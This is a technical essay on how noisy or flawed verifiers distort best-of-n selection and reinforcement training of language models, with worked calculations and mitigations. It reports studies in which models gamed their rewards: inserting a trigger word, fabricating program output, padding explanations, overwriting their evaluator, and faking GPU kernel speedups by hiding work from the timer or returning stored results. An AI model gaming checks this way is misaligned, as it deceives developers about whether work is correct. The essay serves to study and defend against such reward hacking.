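### Why the top score is the least reliable

Suppose all samples are equally good, and each score is the true quality plus noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of eight scores is then 1.4 above the true quality, and the highest of 100 is 2.5 above it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this overestimate to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

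If the samples do differ in quality, selecting the highest-scoring one also brings some real improvement. When quality varies as much as the noise, the best of 100 scores about 3.5 above the average, and half of that difference is real. More samples still help in this case. But they can hurt when a few samples have far larger errors than the rest, perhaps because they exploit a bug, since a large enough batch will usually contain one of them. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the best-of-n choice changes direction at most once as n grows, so if it rises and then falls, drawing more samples will not raise it again.

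### False positives on hard prompts

With right-or-wrong rewards, the most damaging error is a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

The table uses f = 0.01. Training is based only on whether each sample was accepted, so the pass@8 weights depend on the acceptance rate, p + f(1 − p), instead of p.

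| Success probability (p) | Accepted answers that are right | Prompt weight under pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 7.0 |
| 0.001 | 9% | 7.4 |

Pass@8 therefore puts the most weight on the prompts where an accepted answer is least likely to be correct. If half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, wrong answers get about 3% of the credit for accepted answers in mean-reward training and 41% under pass@8, with the same verifier and samples.

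Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect of difficulty in code. They let models retry HumanEval problems until a program passed the ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. With more attempts, a larger share of the accepted programs was wrong, because the models solved the easy problems early and kept retrying the hard ones. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. With that penalty, an accepted answer is worth having only if it is right more than 80% of the time. In the table's example, that requires p to be above about 0.04.

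*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar problem in training models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Early, smaller models often cheated by calling the existing library version. When a model couldn't write a correct kernel, these cheats were probably the only samples with a positive reward, and normalising the advantages reinforced them disproportionately. The remedies were stricter format checks and a stronger starting model, which succeeded more often without cheating.

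### From one bad choice to a bad policy

Selecting a wrong answer gives one user a wrong answer, but training on it also makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

Suppose that one sample in a thousand exploits a bug and outscores every legitimate answer. Best-of-8 returns the exploit 0.8% of the time, and this rate stays the same however often people use the model. But suppose a developer trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-8 choices, and repeats this with each new policy. The exploit's share of single samples then rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, 6%, 40% and 98% over four rounds. Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller, but they can compound in the same way.

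When rewards are only right or wrong, pass@k training partly limits how often the model exploits an error in the verifier. Once the verifier accepts half the samples on a prompt, the pass@8 weight on that prompt is only 0.06, so training does little to make the exploit more common. Mean-reward training would keep reinforcing the exploit until nearly every sample used it. However, the low weight also stops the model from learning the correct answer to that prompt, because samples that use the exploit already count as correct.

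### Random noise and systematic flaws

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. Random noise doesn't depend on the answer's content, so the policy can't learn to trigger it. A systematic flaw is tied to something in the answer, such as a particular word, and new samples trigger it repeatedly.

Random flips of right-or-wrong rewards shrink the average learning signal by the factor

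1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. While the factor is positive, the signal still points the right way. In one of the studies they cover, a 7B Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. The tolerance has limits, since an 8B Llama model collapsed with flips on 30% of the questions.

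Random noise in the reward can distort a risk-seeking objective in ways that drawing fresh samples doesn't correct. If a verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers, at least one of 32 attempts will almost always be accepted. The pass@32 weight on a prompt that the model almost never solves then drops from 32 to about 1.2, which removes most of the intended emphasis on hard prompts.

With graded rewards, the distortion comes from noise that is larger for some outputs than for others. Such noise averages out in mean-reward training, but the exponential objective from earlier adds a bonus of (β/2) × the noise variance. Suppose two programs are equally fast on average, but the noise in their timing scores has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. At β = 8, the bonuses are 0.04 and 0.36, so training favours the noisier program. Averaging nine timings of that program before computing the reward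 would cut its bonus to 0.04.

Systematic errors in a checker can do much more damage than random ones. Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, and planted errors in an otherwise exact checker. Moderate random noise only delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to put the word in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final pass@1 of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker.

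The initial error rate did not predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results. Rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers usually faded because genuine successes outcompeted them. This protection is presumably weakest on hard prompts, where genuine successes are rare.

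A flaw is also more dangerous if it applies to many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem. In the base model, this wrong answer had about 13% of the total probability of accepted answers. When each problem had a different accepted error, training cut that share to 2.5%, because training on the 63 problems where an error was rejected also made it less likely on the problem where it was accepted, through the shared weights. When all the problems accepted the same error, the share ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points on average.

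### Over-optimised reward models

A 2022 scaling study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that true quality under best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows. In a more recent example, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3B Llama model and used a learned reward model to pick one. On grade-school maths, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, very different from the maths on which the reward model did well, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

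*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which 25% of the labels used to train the reward model were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. With that reward model, best-of-n started to get worse after only 16 samples.

These experiments only select answers, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same divergence during training. A 4B model had to explain an access-control program's decisions by naming the features that caused them, a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. One faulty verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it ignored irrelevant additions. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Its score from the faulty verifier reached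 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

### Weak tests and faulty timers

Models do not always exploit weak unit tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5B coding model with GRPO on 250 basic Python problems. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other about a hundred newer tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on held-out problems the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer tests, about half were truly wrong. Their share did not grow during training, and the base model already made the same mistakes. The study covered only small models and 400 steps of GRPO, and did not include training on pass@k.

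Other models did learn to exploit their tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the model had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the predicted labels. Models trained on such rewards listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. When another model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

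Rewards for speed are especially vulnerable to errors, because an exploit can score far higher than any legitimate program could. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the timer measured only the chip's main queue of work. Of 250 kernels the trained model wrote, 82 moved work to other queues, which made the overall speedup appear to be 18 times. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating during reinforcement learning, including running a new kernel but ignoring its result.

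Search can find such exploits without any training. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran a kernel-optimising agent on 235 problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as cheating. In some early runs in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the reported speedup was above 1,000 times. A kernel could pass the correctness checks by returning stored results after its first run.

Mathematical searches have the same weakness. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with a language model, found such loopholes. Some arose because the verifier checked only certain points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) sought a formula to measure progress in a geometric procedure. Early runs exploited a loophole by using a count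 of the objects created so far, which shows how long the procedure has been running.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether a risk-seeking objective makes exploitation worse. None of the training studies that Gupta and Joshi tabulate uses such an objective, and no published comparison of risk-seeking and mean-reward training on the same faulty reward has been found. The closest evidence is the noise test in deep symbolic regression, but that noise was random.

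The calculations above suggest that pass@k training would amplify rare false positives on hard prompts faster at first, then reinforce them less once they became common. Graded rewards offer less protection, because a new exploit can always outscore the last one. A useful experiment would train a model with each objective on a reward with a known flaw and measure the true reward throughout.

Verifier scores alone can't show whether correctness rose or fell. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports runs in which acceptance rose while correctness fell, and others in which both rose. It also shows that the same verifier scores can fit either outcome, depending on which accepted answers are correct.

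### Re-scoring the winners

The simplest check is to score the winners again with a verifier that played no part in choosing them. If the first scores were high only because of random noise, the new ones will fall back to the average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared kernels on three machines with the same type of AMD chip and found that a different kernel was fastest on each, so they reported separate results for each machine, averaged over ten trials. A developer who re-scores ten finalists and picks the highest new score needs a third measurement, because choosing again brings back some of the same bias.

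Re-scoring also works well against false positives if the verifiers make independent mistakes. On a prompt with p = 0.01, if each verifier passes 1% of wrong answers, adding a second one raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 50% to 99%. If both verifiers accept the same wrong answers, the share stays at 50%. Language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine of them were equivalent to about two independent votes.

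An accurate verifier that takes too many resources to run at every step can still help during training. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so the inexact verifier still couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

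### Stronger tests

Before training, a developer can sample answers from the base model and see which wrong ones the verifier accepts. Zhang did this with 16 programs per problem, and the results predicted on which problems the verifier would later reward wrong code (a rank correlation of 0.80). This check can't find exploits that the base model never produces.

Which errors the developer fixes matters. In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. They recommend first fixing the mistakes that the model repeats across prompts. New tests also need checking, since Gupta and Joshi report that tests written by language models to repair a benchmark were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution.

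When the reward is speed, the program that measures it also needs protection. Lin and colleagues fix the chip's clock speed, clear its cache, run each submission in a separate process and scan the code for known tricks, though the scan cannot catch new ones.

### Reading the top samples

A person should read the highest-scoring samples, especially after a sudden jump in the reward. The organisers of the kernel competition reviewed Yuksekgonul and colleagues' winning program and found that it stored intermediate values at reduced precision. The rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could make full workloads numerically unstable, and the tests did not measure stability.

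Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Reading a model's outputs works best for catching obvious cheats. The wrong programs that Zhang examined looked like honest attempts, and the padded explanations described by Arunkumar and colleagues cited more features without becoming unusually long. A developer should therefore also track simple counts of whatever the verifier fails to penalise.

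### Capping rewards and staying near the base model

A cap limits how much one exploit can dominate an update. Suppose a legitimate kernel is twice as fast as the original and an exploit appears to be 1,000 times as fast. Under max@2, the exploit's lead in that pair is 998, but with rewards capped at 3, it is 1. The exploit still gets the higher reward, so the cap weakens the update toward it without reversing it. A cap also does nothing when rewards are only 0 or 1, and it can hide a real breakthrough. One option is to base the cap on a physical limit, such as the shortest possible running times that Lin and colleagues calculate from the hardware, because any score beyond that limit must be an error.

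A penalty for moving away from the base model works best against exploits that the base model rarely produces. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy for the average reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ)

Suppose an exploit scores 0.4 more than the honest answers, which all score the same, and has a probability of 0.001 in the base model. Its probability rises to 5% with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, and to 75% with λ = 0.05. A stronger penalty therefore limits the exploit, but it also limits rare correct answers, which a risk-seeking objective is meant to find.

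When rewards are binary, the penalty can't separate correct answers from false positives. Li and colleagues point out that answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities at this optimum. If half of the base model's probability on accepted answers to a prompt is on wrong ones, half still is after training, whatever the value of λ.

Yu and colleagues apply a related penalty when selecting answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract its prediction error from the score, which penalises unusual answers. At 512 samples, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on grade-school maths and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the hard reasoning tasks. Choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model's score reached 22.1% on the reasoning tasks, so including that score lowered accuracy there.

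### Using a smaller k

Lowering k shifts weight away from the prompts whose acceptances are least reliable. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard prompts, wrong answers get 41% of the credit at k = 8, 12% at k = 4 and under 5% at k = 2. But the model also learns less from real successes on hard prompts. A developer could instead keep the larger k and have a second verifier confirm any success on a prompt where acceptances are rare. This adds few checks because there are few such successes.

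At selection time, the developer can look for the number of samples that maximizes true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds this number from examples that have both the selector's score and the true reward. It can also tune a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring sample but not always the highest. Both uses need some trustworthy labels, and the best setting may change if the policy or the prompts change.
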